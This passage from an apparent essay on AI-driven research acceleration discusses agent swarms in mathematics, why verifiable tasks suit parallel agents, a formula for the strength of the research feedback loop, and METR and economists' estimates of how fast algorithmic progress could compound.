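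### Swarms in mathematics

The best argument for large teams of agents comes from mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

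Naam replies that we can't infer from the size of the team what the additional agents contributed. OpenAI would have to repeat the attempt with 100 agents, or with one agent working for far longer, to find out.

Mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, and a checker recognises every correct solution, then 10 agents have about a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, 100 agents have a 63 per cent chance, and 1,000 are almost certain to succeed. Without the checker, somebody would have to find the few right answers among hundreds of wrong ones.

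The same arithmetic can also produce the logarithmic returns that Naam describes. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in one group, 0.1 per cent in a second group, 0.01 per cent in a third, and so on, each tenfold increase in agents brings roughly one more group within reach.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics because its results are measurable and much of its progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. He expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week.

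Checking a new training method is harder than checking a proof, which takes little computation and gives a definite answer. A training method has to be tested by experiment, and although a training run produces a number, a small run can give the wrong answer about a large model, as Wen and colleagues showed in their comparison of optimizers. If 10,000 agents propose 10,000 new methods, the company still has to test them on its chips. Speeding up code that runs on a chip is much closer to mathematics, because the program either gives the same output faster or it does not. Large teams of agents should therefore help some parts of AI research a great deal, and help least where only a large training run can show whether an idea works.

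### Is the loop too weak?

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says better data could change his mind. His estimate is at the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the public figures. In the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop falls short by a factor of less than 2 if Anthropic's engineers estimated their fourfold gain correctly, and by a factor of 5 to 10 if only a tenth of the research budget is spent on running AI researchers.

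METR's findings, which came out after both of Naam's posts, suggest a stronger loop than his. Let s be the strength of the loop, with 1 as the point at which it sustains itself. When staff and chips grow steadily and s is below 1, the loop multiplies the growth they produce:

growth of efficiency = r × growth of staff and chips / (1 − s)

A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an s of 0.1 to 0.2, so algorithms would improve only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without it. The 23 per cent gain from the OpenAI survey is within Naam's range. For algorithms to improve 1.7 times as fast, the speedup that METR's guess implies for Anthropic's progress as a whole, s would have to be about 0.4.

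The formula describes steady growth, but progress in 2026 was not steady. If good coding agents arrive all at once, research effort jumps and progress speeds up for a while, even when the loop is weak. METR's doubled pace could partly reflect such a jump, in which case 0.4 is too high. The doubled pace could also be an early stage of a loop that is getting stronger with each model. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

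According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Their conclusion about difficulty is well supported, but progress can still accelerate if the number of useful researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

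OpenAI came close to restricting compute in August 2026, but only for one family of models. After it confined Astra to more secure research environments, the number of chips used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per cent in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use barely changed. The episode shows how easily a laboratory can move chips between uses, but it is not evidence about progress when total compute is fixed.

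If a company's staff and chips both stopped growing, a loop with an s of 0.4 would make the slowdown more gradual but would not prevent it. In the earlier example of frozen effort, the growth rate of efficiency halved after 14 months. With the loop, it would halve after about 23 months.
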